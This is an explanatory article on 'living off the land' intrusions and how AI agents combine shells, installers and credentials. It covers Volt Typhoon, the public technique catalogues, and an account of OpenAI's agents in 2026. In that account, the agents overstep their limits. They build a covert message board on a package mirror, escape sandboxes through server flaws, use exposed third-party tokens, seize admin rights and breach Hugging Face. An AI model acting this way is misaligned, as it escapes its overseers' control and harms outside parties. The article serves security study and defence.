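# AI agents that build intrusion capability from tools already around them

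## What does it mean to live off the land, and how could an AI agent do it?

Living off the land means intruding on computer systems with legitimate tools, accounts and services that are already there. The intruder brings little or no malware (software written to do harm) and instead uses what the organisation's own administrators use every day, such as a scripting shell, a remote-access program or a valid password. *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024), a press release from the US National Security Agency, defines the practice by the same contrast between existing tools and introduced code. AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools that let them act on a computer, now work in the same environments, and their owners often give them a shell and a password at the start.

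### Where the term comes from

The term "living off the land" goes back to a conference talk given on 28 September 2013 by Christopher Campbell and Matthew Graeber. Both had worked on government red teams, groups that attack a network with its owner's permission to test it. In *Living Off the Land*, Campbell and Graeber (2013) complained that antivirus products and watchful administrators were looking for the attacker's tools. They proposed bringing none, arguing that Microsoft already ships everything an intruder needs to get into a Windows network and "live there forever".

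They don't claim in their abstract to have coined the phrase. Later writers gave them the credit, including the security vendor Armor, which traces the concept to this talk. The practice is older than the talk, which probably just gave it a name. In a white paper, the security firm Symantec dates such methods back decades, especially on Unix systems, and treats their spread to Windows as the newer trend.

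The term has never had a firm definition. A follow-up talk at DerbyCon, *Living Off the Land 2* (2016), described a philosophy of thriving on "mostly" the tools in the target environment, and recommended it to defenders as well. *Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021), a study of Windows malware, found no consensus on which programs count. It included any program with a recognised legitimate use that helps an attack, even signed administration tools that are not already present but are easy to install. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies also included the remote-management software that companies buy to run their own machines. Counting tools that are easy to install matters more for agents than for human intruders, since many agents come with a package installer.

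### Why intruders bring nothing

Living off the land works mostly because defenders trust built-in tools. Such a tool carries its maker's digital signature, and administrators run it daily, so security products may treat it as safe. CISA found that administrators sometimes ask for this treatment because they worry that the security product will block their own work.

Deleting built-in tools such as PowerShell, the scripting shell that comes with Windows, would break software that companies depend on. Bitdefender (2025), a security company that was developing a product to counter attackers' misuse of such tools, found PowerShell active on 73% of its customers' endpoints, meaning laptops, desktops and servers. It had expected to find PowerShell mainly on administrators' machines, but the number was higher partly because ordinary applications run it in the background. An older Microsoft tool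 that was due for retirement was also in regular use for the same reason.

Defenders can also recognise malware by its files and its behaviour. Antivirus programs compare files against known malicious ones, and a built-in tool is the same legitimate file on every machine. *Malware-Free Intrusions*, an early explanation from the security vendor CrowdStrike, points out that even malware no one has seen before is conspicuous, because an unfamiliar program starts up, changes files and connects to the network. An intruder who behaves like an employee causes fewer of these events. Bitdefender quotes a message from the leader of the BlackBasta ransomware group: "We never drop tools on machines".

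The last reason is that living off the land saves money. Custom attack tools take time and skill to write, and defenders can make them worthless by learning to recognise them. CISA reported that its red teams had shown how an attacker could take over an organisation's whole Windows network with "little to no investment in tooling". Needing so little tooling makes intrusion easier for people who could not have written the tools themselves.

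### Volt Typhoon

The usual human example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In May 2023, CISA and its partners disclosed that the group was using built-in administration tools to pass for routine activity on American networks. CISA's fuller account nine months later, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, called living off the land a hallmark of the group's work. It reported confirmed intrusions at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam. It also reported signs that the group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

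The agencies assessed with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical services in a crisis. They did not think it was there mainly to steal secrets, because its choice of targets was a poor fit for ordinary espionage. In one confirmed case, the group had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021, whereas counting back five years from the agencies' advisory gives early 2019. A gap of that size is unsurprising when an intruder leaves so few traces.

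The group is still active. In October 2026, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen, described three years of its operations and said they had notified hundreds of victims. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the group now reaches its targets through chains of hijacked routers and other devices, which it can rebuild in under two minutes. It relied more on these chains after US authorities disrupted an earlier relay network in early 2024. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

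The new research also qualifies the agencies' view of the motive. Mike Horka, who led it, told Zetter (*Silent Train*, 2026) that his team had seen the group take documents about military operations, and that he thinks the group is both spying and preparing for disruption. Zetter also reports that the intruders often stay for only minutes or hours at a time. The group can still keep its access for years if it holds working credentials, because it can leave and log in again later.

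Volt Typhoon is a less pure example of living off the land than its reputation suggests. Kapko reports that the group has exploited or abused more than 27 classes of device, in some cases through flaws that had no fix yet. CISA and its partner agencies had already reported in 2024 that the group typically gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing appliance, then uses valid accounts and built-in tools. They said it "rarely" uses malware once inside, though they did find a credential-stealing program in some cases. Living off the land describes what these intruders do after they get in, and stopping that takes different defences from stopping the entry itself.

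### How common is it?

Published shares run from under a tenth to over four-fifths. They can differ that much because each counts something different.

Barr-Smith and colleagues produced the most careful estimate of how often Windows malware lives off the land, though it is now old. They collected 31,805,549 samples of Windows software, including about 740,000 harmless programs for comparison. For 16,048,202 samples they obtained behaviour reports, which record what a program did when a scanning service ran it in isolation. They counted a sample as living off the land if it ran at least one legitimate tool of the relevant kind. On average, 9.41% of ordinary criminal malware did so, with individual collections ranging from 5.42% to 12.72%. The share was 26.26% among malware from state-linked groups and 2.05% among the harmless programs.

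Barr-Smith and colleagues measured how often malicious programs use the tools around them, a narrower question than how often people break in this way. An intruder who brings no malware leaves no sample, so the study could not count intrusions that relied entirely on existing tools. The state-linked figure also rests on a small collection of 16,232 files, which the researchers gathered from public reports about such groups, and analysts tend to write reports about the campaigns they find interesting. The gap between 9% and 26% is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference between better-resourced attackers and others, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

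The most widely cited figure today is that 84% of major attacks use these techniques. ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* and Bitdefender's *2025 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2025) both repeat it. It comes from the same Bitdefender research that found PowerShell on 73% of endpoints, which Martin Zugec, the company's technical solutions director, described in a contributed article in May 2025. His colleagues analysed 700,000 security incidents from their own platform and found that 84% of the high-severity ones involved a built-in program. As a check, they looked at their managed-service customers, where the share was 85%.

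The 84% figure is the share of serious attacks in which built-in tools played some part, not the share that relied on them. An attack that arrived with a large piece of ransomware and ran one built-in command would count as having "involved" such tools. And if PowerShell runs on nearly three-quarters of all machines in ordinary use, it would be rather strange for a serious attack to use no built-in program at all. The article gives no count of the high-severity incidents, and Bitdefender says it did the work to support a product, though neither fact makes the number wrong.

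According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the company's detections in 2025 were malware-free, up from 51% in 2020. CrowdStrike sells detection of such activity, and the count comes from its own customers. A larger problem is that "malware-free" is a broad category. Under a definition that CPO Magazine relayed from the company's reporting on 2019, an attack qualifies if its initial tactic left no file, or fragment of one, on disk. That includes logins with stolen passwords and malicious code that runs only in memory.

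The malware-free category includes some attacks that are not living off the land and excludes some that are. A stolen login fits a broad idea of living off the land, since the account was already there. Code that runs in memory does not fit, because the intruder brought it, even though it never became a file. The report's 2025 examples go further and include software supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a product before the victim installs it. On the other side, every sample that Barr-Smith and colleagues counted was malware, so none would have counted as malware-free, however many built-in tools it used.

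This distinction tends to get lost in retelling. ITPro's *Malware-free attacks surged in 2024*, which covered the previous year's figure of 79%, described malware-free attacks as ones where intruders abuse tools already on the device. A reader would reasonably conclude that four in five attacks involve living off the land. Neither CrowdStrike's data nor Bitdefender's can support that conclusion, though both are consistent with intruders routinely using built-in tools.

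### An agent among the tools

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, passes some of that text to tools as instructions, feeds the results back, and repeats this until the task ends. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) describes its harness as "a simple tool-calling loop". Many harnesses are little more than that, though they also hold the agent's instructions and permissions. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can reach. An artifact is anything in that environment that the agent can use, whether a program, a file, a credential, a service or a permission.

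Suppose a retailer wants an agent to draw a weekly sales chart. The harness includes a shell so the agent can run a plotting script, and a package installer so it can add the plotting libraries itself. The sandbox also contains a stored credential that an existing script uses to fetch the sales table from the company's database.

Each of the three artifacts has an ordinary purpose and is limited on its own. The shell can run only what is on the machine, the installer adds software but doesn't use it, and the credential does nothing until a program logs in with it. Together they let the agent install a general-purpose database program, log in, and read every table that the credential opens. If the sales table lists shops by number and the chart would look better with names, the agent may well fetch the names from a table that nobody meant it to see. No software has malfunctioned and no one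 is worse off, but the agent has done something that none of the three artifacts was there for.

The retailer approved three items, which can be combined in four ways. Ten items could be combined in more than a thousand. Most combinations are useless, but an administrator who approves each item separately has reviewed none of them. The sandbox does not solve this problem either, because the installer is useful only if the sandbox has an opening to a source of packages, and the credential only if it has one to the database. The agent in the example uses both openings, which are there for it to use.

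Campbell and Graeber recommended built-in tools as a way to hide, and the agencies that tracked Volt Typhoon give the same reason for its habits. The retailer's agent, however, has nobody to hide from and uses the tools around it because they are available and they work. An agent could therefore use the same methods as a careful human intruder without trying to hide, and it might behave differently in other ways, such as how much detectable activity it generates.

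### Who is intruding?

Three situations share the description "an AI agent living off the land", and they raise different worries.

In directed use, a person tells the agent to break into a system. The person may be a criminal or a tester who has the owner's consent. The agent does the work a human operator used to do, and the open questions are whether it is skilled enough and whether it uses built-in tools or something else.

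In undirected use, nobody asks for an intrusion, but the agent goes beyond its permitted tools to finish an ordinary task. The retailer's chart is a mild example. Skill matters less here than disposition, meaning how often an agent exceeds its permissions and under what conditions.

An intruder can also live off the land by using an AI assistant that the victim has already installed. In this case the assistant is one of the built-in tools, and the intruder is the one living off the land. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers abused legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations, giving them malicious prompts to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. Zeki Turedi, a field technology chief at the company, told ITPro that losing control of such an assistant is more dangerous than losing control of PowerShell, because organisations give assistants all the privileges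 of a human user and assistants reach across more systems. An assistant with narrow permissions would be much less useful to an intruder, and Turedi gives no figure for how many have broad ones.

Small models are also limited as agents. Fleshman and Lucas tested one that ships with a web browser. It planned poorly when given an open-ended goal, but it completed a simulated operation in 41 of 50 trials when they supplied the plan.

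A real case can combine these situations. If a tester tells an agent to attack one system and the agent goes on to attack another that the tester never mentioned, the first attack is directed use and the second is undirected. A borrowed assistant also acts on a person's orders once it receives the intruder's instructions, but the victim supplied the agent and its permissions, so how much harm it can do depends on the victim's settings.

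### Repurposing and exploiting

In all three situations, repurposing is distinct from exploitation. Repurposing means using a legitimate artifact for something its owner did not intend, without breaking it, whereas an exploit uses a flaw to make software misbehave. Volt Typhoon uses an exploit when it enters through a faulty appliance. It then turns to repurposing when it logs in with an administrator's password and runs an administrator's tools, since every program involved works as designed. Barr-Smith and colleagues likewise found that many of the malware techniques they catalogued use a system tool for its intended purpose.

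A practical way to distinguish exploiting a flaw from repurposing a tool is by the remedy. A vendor can fix a flaw with a patch, which closes that route for every customer who installs it. Repurposing leaves nothing to patch, so the owner has to remove a tool, narrow a permission or monitor more closely on each system.

Whether an agent exploited an unknown flaw or used existing tools also affects what we can conclude from an incident. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw takes rare technical ability, but combining a shell, an installer and a password is more ordinary, and weaker models might manage it too. Someone who treats the two as the same could overrate the agent's skill, or could conclude that better patching would have prevented an incident in which no patch was missing.

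Some cases are hard to classify as either the use of a working feature or the exploitation of a flaw. CISA attributes much of what living off the land makes possible to software defects and insecure default settings. A default password is hard to classify because the product works as designed but the design is bad. The malicious prompts that CrowdStrike reported at 90 organisations are even harder to classify, because an assistant is meant to follow instructions, but no owner would consider it sound if it followed a stranger's.

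Repurposing also depends on what the owner intended, which owners seldom write down. A credential's permissions, by contrast, are on record, so anyone can check whether an agent stayed within them. In the retailer's case, the agent read a table that its credential allowed it to read, and the only evidence that it shouldn't have may be the memory of whoever stored the credential.

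## What do the public catalogues of these techniques say about the paths an agent might take?

Security researchers have spent years recording how tools can be used in ways their owners didn't intend. They publish the results as technique catalogues, which are structured lists of methods that intruders have used or that researchers have shown to be possible. The catalogues are a good guide to what an agent could do on an ordinary company network with, for example, a shell and a stored password. They are much less useful for predicting what it would choose to do, or what it could do in the sandboxes and build systems where many agents work.

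### What a catalogue entry records

Most of the other catalogues use MITRE ATT&CK as their reference point. MITRE (2019), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, says ATT&CK is based on real-world observations and on open research contributed by the security community. It is free to use. MITRE (2026) has since set up an independent advisory council to support the programme in the long term.

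ATT&CK sorts intruders' behaviour by purpose. A tactic is a goal, such as getting credentials, and a technique is a way of reaching it. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. For example, running commands through a scripting shell is a technique, and doing so with PowerShell is a sub-technique. Each entry has an identifying number, a description, and links to the hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns that public reports connect with it. It also links to ways of preventing the behaviour and advice on which records would reveal it.

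Version 20 of MITRE's catalogue came out on 13 October 2026. For company systems, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, along with 703 detection strategies. There are smaller sets for phones and industrial control systems. The examples of techniques in use come from 182 groups and 61 campaigns. The new version adds AI-related techniques and a campaign in which intruders used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

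Volunteers maintain LOLBAS, a much narrower project for Windows. Its project page, *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*, sets the goal of documenting every program, script and code library that is useful for living off the land. To qualify, a file must carry Microsoft's signature, come with Windows or from Microsoft, and have some "unexpected" function. An entry gives the file's usual location, the kind of function (such as downloading or copying), the privileges it needs and the matching ATT&CK technique. Many entries also point to detection rules.

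Those two conditions exclude many tools that intruders use. Remote-management products from other companies don't meet the signature requirement, and LOLBAS generally leaves out tools that do exactly what their maker intended. The retailer's agent used an installer, a database program and a stored password, and may well have used nothing that LOLBAS lists.

The equivalent for Unix-like systems, such as Linux and macOS, is GTFOBins, a curated list of programs that people can use to get around local security restrictions "in misconfigured systems". GitPedia's *GTFOBins.github.io* dates the project to 2018 and shows it was still active in June 2026. An entry records what a program can do beyond its obvious job, such as reading a file or opening a shell, and the conditions under which that gets past a restriction. Usually the program works properly, but an administrator has given it the wrong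 rights. Agents' sandboxes often run Linux, so GTFOBins is probably closer to an agent's usual surroundings than LOLBAS is. Each project lists hundreds of programs.

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, which has the same structure as ATT&CK but covers attacks on AI systems. Its entries link techniques to countermeasures and case studies. Since autumn 2025 they have carried a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence behind the technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an authorised exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. This scale, which ATT&CK, LOLBAS and GTFOBins lack, helps readers separate likely methods from merely possible ones.

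LOLAI's *Living Off The Land AI*, the newest list, is a community database of AI agents that an intruder could abuse, much as LOLBAS is for Windows programs. In January 2026 it held ten entries: five autonomous agents, four code editors and one command-line tool. Each entry records what the agent can do and reach, how an intruder could misuse it, which traces defenders should look for, and the corresponding ATT&CK techniques. Eight of the ten list some form of command-line access as a capability. The database was far from complete, since it omitted Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent.

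### What ATLAS has added for agents

For its first several years, ATLAS was mainly a reference on attacks against models, such as tampering with their training data. That changed in autumn 2025, when Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, contributed 14 techniques and sub-techniques. The release that included them covered taking credentials from an agent's configuration, discovering which tools the agent has, tampering with its memory, and extracting data through its tools.

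In November 2025 MITRE added a tactic for command and control, which is how an intruder sends instructions to machines they already control. According to Zenity, the first update of 2026 added techniques for gathering credentials through an agent's tools, destroying data with those tools, luring agents that browse the web, and misusing the interface to a commercial AI service. The last technique came from a real case called SesameOp, in which a backdoor used an OpenAI service as a hidden channel for commands. Zenity describes this as living off the land.

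Arpashree's *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI*, written for the agent-security vendor Akto, reports a further technique from February 2026, in which tools work as described until people approve them and then turn malicious. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in what a model reads, records that by October 2026 ATLAS also had an entry for autonomous communication by AI agents, with two sub-techniques.

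ATLAS appears to have grown by about half since autumn 2025, when it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, or 112 in total. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 and 56 for that November. A later count by EC-Council, a security training body, lists 170 techniques, apparently including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

That growth partly reflects how much work companies put into the catalogue, so it is not a reliable measure of attacks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say a joint project helped develop, update and expand ATLAS through more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They thank 16 organisations, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and several banks, and some of those companies sell protection against the techniques they add. MITRE's own maturity scale also allows entries based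 on laboratory work alone, although Arpashree writes that every documented technique traces to something that actually happened.

ATLAS also has a limitation that more entries of the same kind won't remove. Its entries usually involve an agent that someone attacks or abuses to reach a victim, so it is useful, along with LOLAI, when an intruder borrows an assistant that is already installed. When a person directs their own agent against a company's servers, most of what the agent does falls under ATT&CK. Neither ATLAS nor ATT&CK fits well when an agent goes past its permissions with nobody directing it, because both define their subject as the behaviour of adversaries. The case of the retailer's agent involves no adversary. Under the maturity scale, a method that only such agents had used would not obviously count as "realized", however often they used it.

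### Why the catalogues might predict an agent's methods

*AI, Automation and Attacks*, an opinion piece from Unit 42, the threat-research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports the view of Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, that the techniques for compromising a system depend on that system's technology, not on the technology used to attack it. For example, an administrator's password opens the same servers whether a person or a program uses it. If Piazza is right, the catalogues that researchers compiled from human intrusions also list an agent's options, which is a reason to use them as forecasts.

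Unit 42 draws on hundreds of incident investigations, in which AI had made attacks faster without much changing the methods. Its owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells security products, though reporting that existing controls still work is not an obvious way to sell more of them. A bigger limitation is that the cases mostly involved people using AI for help. Piazza's colleague Richard Emerson considers fully autonomous attacks an emerging capability, so the investigations provide little evidence about what an agent does when it chooses every step itself.

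Anthropic has better data on AI use, though it too comes from a company describing misuse of its own product. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted 13,873 actions, which all fitted categories in ATT&CK and together included all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time.

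The perfect fit is weaker support for the catalogue than it appears, because it results partly from how Guru and colleagues chose the accounts. They picked accounts with enough detail to map the activity onto ATT&CK, so activity that was hard to map was less likely to be included. ATT&CK's categories are also broad. One covers developing tools for an attack, which could include nearly any malicious program someone might ask a model to write. Still, the accounts cover a year of varied activity, and it seems fair to conclude that AI-assisted intruders rarely take individual actions that ATT&CK has no name for.

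A second argument applies to models in particular, because they were almost certainly trained on the catalogues. ATT&CK, LOLBAS and GTFOBins are free on the open web, in the kind of text that companies use for training. A model may already associate a tool with its entry, which a person unfamiliar with the tool would have to look up. This makes the listed methods easier for an agent to recall, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer them.

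In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to act as one of five state-linked hacking groups, with instructions built from that group's ATT&CK page. The agents then attacked simulated networks that other AI agents defended. In the ten runs on a company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the attackers used also appeared on the assigned group's page.

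So an agent can turn a catalogue page into action fairly faithfully. But the instructions pointed these agents towards the answer, so the result doesn't show that the catalogue would have predicted what an agent without a page would do. The remaining 20% to 45% is also ambiguous, because a technique missing from one group's page may still have its own entry elsewhere in ATT&CK.

The agents' uninstructed behaviour is more informative. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, they took over Velociraptor, a legitimate platform the defenders were using to manage their machines, and controlled computers through it. No group's profile had suggested this. ATT&CK does have general entries for intruders who misuse remote-access and software-deployment tools, so a careful reader could have predicted that the agents would misuse this kind of tool, but not which product they would choose without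 knowing what was installed on that network. This is roughly what follows from Piazza's argument.

The outcomes also varied with the environment. All ten runs on the company network ended in compromise, while in all ten on a simulated military network the defenders won or held the attackers to a stalemate, whichever group the agent was imitating. These results are suggestive, but every attacker was the same model imitating different groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether two different models, or a model and a person, would have made the same choices.

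### What the catalogues leave out

If the methods depend on the machine under attack, a catalogue can predict an agent's options only on the kinds of machine it describes. The catalogues grew up around office computers and the servers behind them. LOLBAS covers only Windows, under its own rules. ATT&CK lists 178 groups for company systems, 20 for phones and 14 for industrial control systems. An agent's sandbox may contain little more than a Linux shell, a token for a cloud service and a connection to a package mirror (a server that keeps copies of software for other machines to install), and Piazza's argument gives no assurance about that kind of environment.

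Even on familiar machines, the record has a reporting bias, because it depends on what people noticed and published. *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, a newsletter post by diffuser, describes ATT&CK as a curated historical knowledge base that draws on published reporting. An intrusion can supply an example only if someone detects it, works out what happened and publishes an account that MITRE judges good enough to use. Many victims never publish. Security companies see mainly their own customers, and they have reasons to write up the campaigns that will interest readers.

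Public catalogues are probably more likely to miss living-off-the-land intrusions than most other kinds, as Volt Typhoon's long stay in American networks suggests. They will therefore tend to over-represent methods that defenders catch. For agents the bias may take another form, because the company that runs an agent often holds the only complete log of what it did. That company may know what happened and still decide not to publish it.

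New methods also take time to appear in the catalogues. MITRE's *Version History* shows major ATT&CK releases roughly every six months, in April and October, so a method reported in May may not be added until autumn. ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, which suits a field where the tools change quickly.

The lists of built-in tools are incomplete. The security-testing company Pentera (2023) searched for Windows programs that belonged on LOLBAS but were missing from it and found 12, and nobody knows how many more there are. A program's absence from a catalogue is therefore poor evidence that an agent can't use it in an intrusion, especially on a system with a lot of unusual software.

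The catalogues also don't show how often each technique is used. LOLBAS lists a program the same way whether intruders use it daily or one researcher once showed that it could work. The number of groups linked to an ATT&CK entry includes only groups that someone has written about, so it doesn't measure how often the technique is used. Guru and colleagues found that 574 of their 832 accounts used a model to develop attack tools, while only 54 used one to move between machines inside a network. ATT&CK includes both activities but doesn't show this difference.

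MITRE has tried to identify the likeliest techniques for one agent, the open-source OpenClaw. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that a team mapped incidents involving OpenClaw onto ATLAS and looked for techniques on which several attacks depended. This is a sensible way to decide what to defend first, but it is an inference from the incidents that came to light. It also concerns people attacking through an agent, which may differ a good deal from what the agent would do by itself.

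Guru and colleagues think the most serious omission is how actions fit together. Their highest-risk case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. The campaign differed in that an agent carried out large parts of the operation and decided what to do next. Guru and colleagues note that ATT&CK had no identifiers for this kind of autonomous decision-making, and they were discussing changes with MITRE. The October release added techniques related to AI, but a list of techniques will always be better at naming them than at describing how an agent chooses among them.

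### How coverage varies by type of artifact

The catalogues support conclusions about broad types of artifact and little else. They cover scripting tools most thoroughly. LOLBAS and GTFOBins exist largely to document what such programs can do, and ATT&CK adds detection advice and examples of intruders who have used them. An agent with a shell is therefore using tools whose misuse defenders have documented for years.

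The catalogues also cover found credentials well when the credential belongs to a person or an ordinary service account. ATT&CK documents both the theft and the use of valid accounts, and ATLAS now includes credentials in agents' configurations, tools and document stores. OpenAI reports that its own agents used third parties' publicly exposed credentials in this year's intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, so the category is relevant to agents. The catalogues have given less attention to tokens that cloud services issue to programs, although ATT&CK strengthened its guidance on cloud identities in October 2025, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*. The hardest case is a credential that the owner gave the agent on purpose. Entries on stolen or abused accounts do not define when an authorised login becomes an abuse, and the login record may look the same in both cases.

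For remote administration, ATT&CK describes the general behaviour but can't cover every product, as the Velociraptor result illustrates. LOLBAS covers only Microsoft's own tools. Smaller lists include some of the others, and Context Awesome, a directory of such lists, has one for security tools that intruders have misused.

Ordinary web services appear in ATT&CK mainly as channels for intruders to send commands or take data out, and SesameOp extends that pattern to AI services. The entries describe intruders who want to blend in. An agent might use a file-sharing site simply because it needs somewhere to put a large file, a reason the entries don't cover.

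The catalogues give some coverage, but the least, to services that several machines or agents rely on, such as package mirrors, build systems and the connections between agents. ATT&CK's October 2025 version expanded its coverage of build pipelines, the automated systems that turn source code into finished software, and Context Awesome includes a specialised list of tools used in them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates the exploitation of trust between agents among ATLAS's strongest areas, alongside planted instructions and the model supply chain.

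Most of this material, though, concerns an outsider who tampers with the service. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* reproduces an ATLAS entry that mentions public package registries as places where poisoned tools can spread. This differs from an agent finding an unplanned use for a package mirror that nobody has poisoned. The page is from D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, which has not yet linked the entry to any of the digital objects that a defender would protect.

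Connections between an agent and its tools have a similar problem. Many now use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside software and data. As of summer 2026, Arpashree found no ATLAS technique named for the protocol, only broader entries on agent tools and a case study of one compromised server. Links between the two MITRE catalogues are also sparse. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques and found explicit cross-references to ATLAS for 33 of them. An analyst following an agent from its own tools onto an ordinary server would have to make most of the connections between the catalogues by hand.

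## What did OpenAI's agents build from the tools they were given in 2026?

The best-documented case of undirected use began with an unpoisoned package mirror, which is a server for fetching software. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing turned the mirror into a message board. In July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

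Two long accounts came out in August. One was OpenAI's technical report on its own systems and agents. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined the agents' messages and written reasoning during the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

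### A server for software packages

OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents ordinary tools, such as a shell, a browser and a package installer. Many tasks ran without internet access, but the agents still needed software, so OpenAI ran its own package mirror using JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI gave the agents a shared login for this server. Some tasks also had web access through a separate, controlled service.

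The retailer's sandbox had a similar opening. An internal mirror is the cautious way to provide one, since the agent never has to contact a public site, but agents in separate sandboxes all used the same server. According to Wijk and colleagues, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart, so an agent looking through it could find traces of other agents.

### Notes become a message board

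Agents wrote their first known file to the package server on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the documents and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server.

Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its sandbox. In its written reasoning, it considered that an agent elsewhere might have the file. It left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents exploring the server found notes like this one and added their own. The notes gradually became a message board where agents asked for files and shared information.

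These agents had a shell, a login and a server that stored files. None of these tools was made for sending messages, but together they gave the agents a channel between sandboxes that OpenAI had intended to keep separate. Notes stayed on the server after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. None of the agents had been looking for a way into anyone's network.

OpenAI says the agents built and used the board with a login OpenAI had issued, "without exploiting a vulnerability". The independent review did not cover May, so this rests on the company's word. The claim isn't especially self-serving, though, since it means the weakness was in OpenAI's own arrangements and not in JFrog's product.

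### The first way out

Agents soon used the board for more than finding files. On 26 May, they relied partly on information from it to reach the internet through a flaw in the package server. Accounts that begin in July omit this escape.

Other agents did not need to escape because their tasks included web access. On 13 May, one of them searched Hugging Face for the missing protein file using a site user's login token that was already publicly exposed. On 26 May, agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to set up a small relay for sending web requests on Hugging Face's public hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion.

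By late June, some agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On 26 June, agents in that test used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the package server. They then installed plugins, a normal way of extending its software, which let them run their own commands on the server. Their traffic grew so heavy that the server went down on 4 July.

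OpenAI took the server offline, moved to a fresh copy, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes the agents had used to become administrators. The change also erased the message board. The incident responders did not yet know the board existed or why it mattered. The ExploitGym runs resumed on 7 July.

### The board comes back

The earliest July runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Around 19 hours later, an agent found that it could write to part of the rebuilt server using only the permission it needed to install packages. OpenAI dates the new board from this discovery, at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the board's first message to about 23:00. Both times are probably right, because by their account the agent spent seven hours testing what it could do before it used the discovery to ask for help with an impossible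 task. The agent was unaware that a smaller board was already running elsewhere on the same server.

Within three hours of that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others ran on the released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

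The July board is weaker evidence of spontaneous invention than the May board. OpenAI trained the research model while the May board was running, and it reports that training sometimes rewarded improvised communication. The idea was therefore probably not new to the July agents, though they had to find a new place to write.

Agents also used the board to post questions, results and warnings, and worked out ways to share large files. Some set up personal mailboxes, and at least two seem to have come up with the idea independently. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents running out of budget sometimes volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task but would produce useful information for the others.

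The agents developed rules for managing shared resources, including holds and vetoes, but these did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. On 13 July, after one agent had posted under another's name by mistake, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys, although one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

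Later experiments suggest that agents readily use a message board once they know about it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated several reported incidents and found that one configuration line listing a shared board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. Its comparison between a board and a package mirror gave a result unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0003). But because the configuration told the agents that a board existed, the experiment tests whether agents join one, while OpenAI's agents in May had to come up with one.

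### Into Hugging Face

By the first minutes of 8 July, before the new board had any messages, agents had used another previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet again. On 9 July, they also took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a more convenient base for working online.

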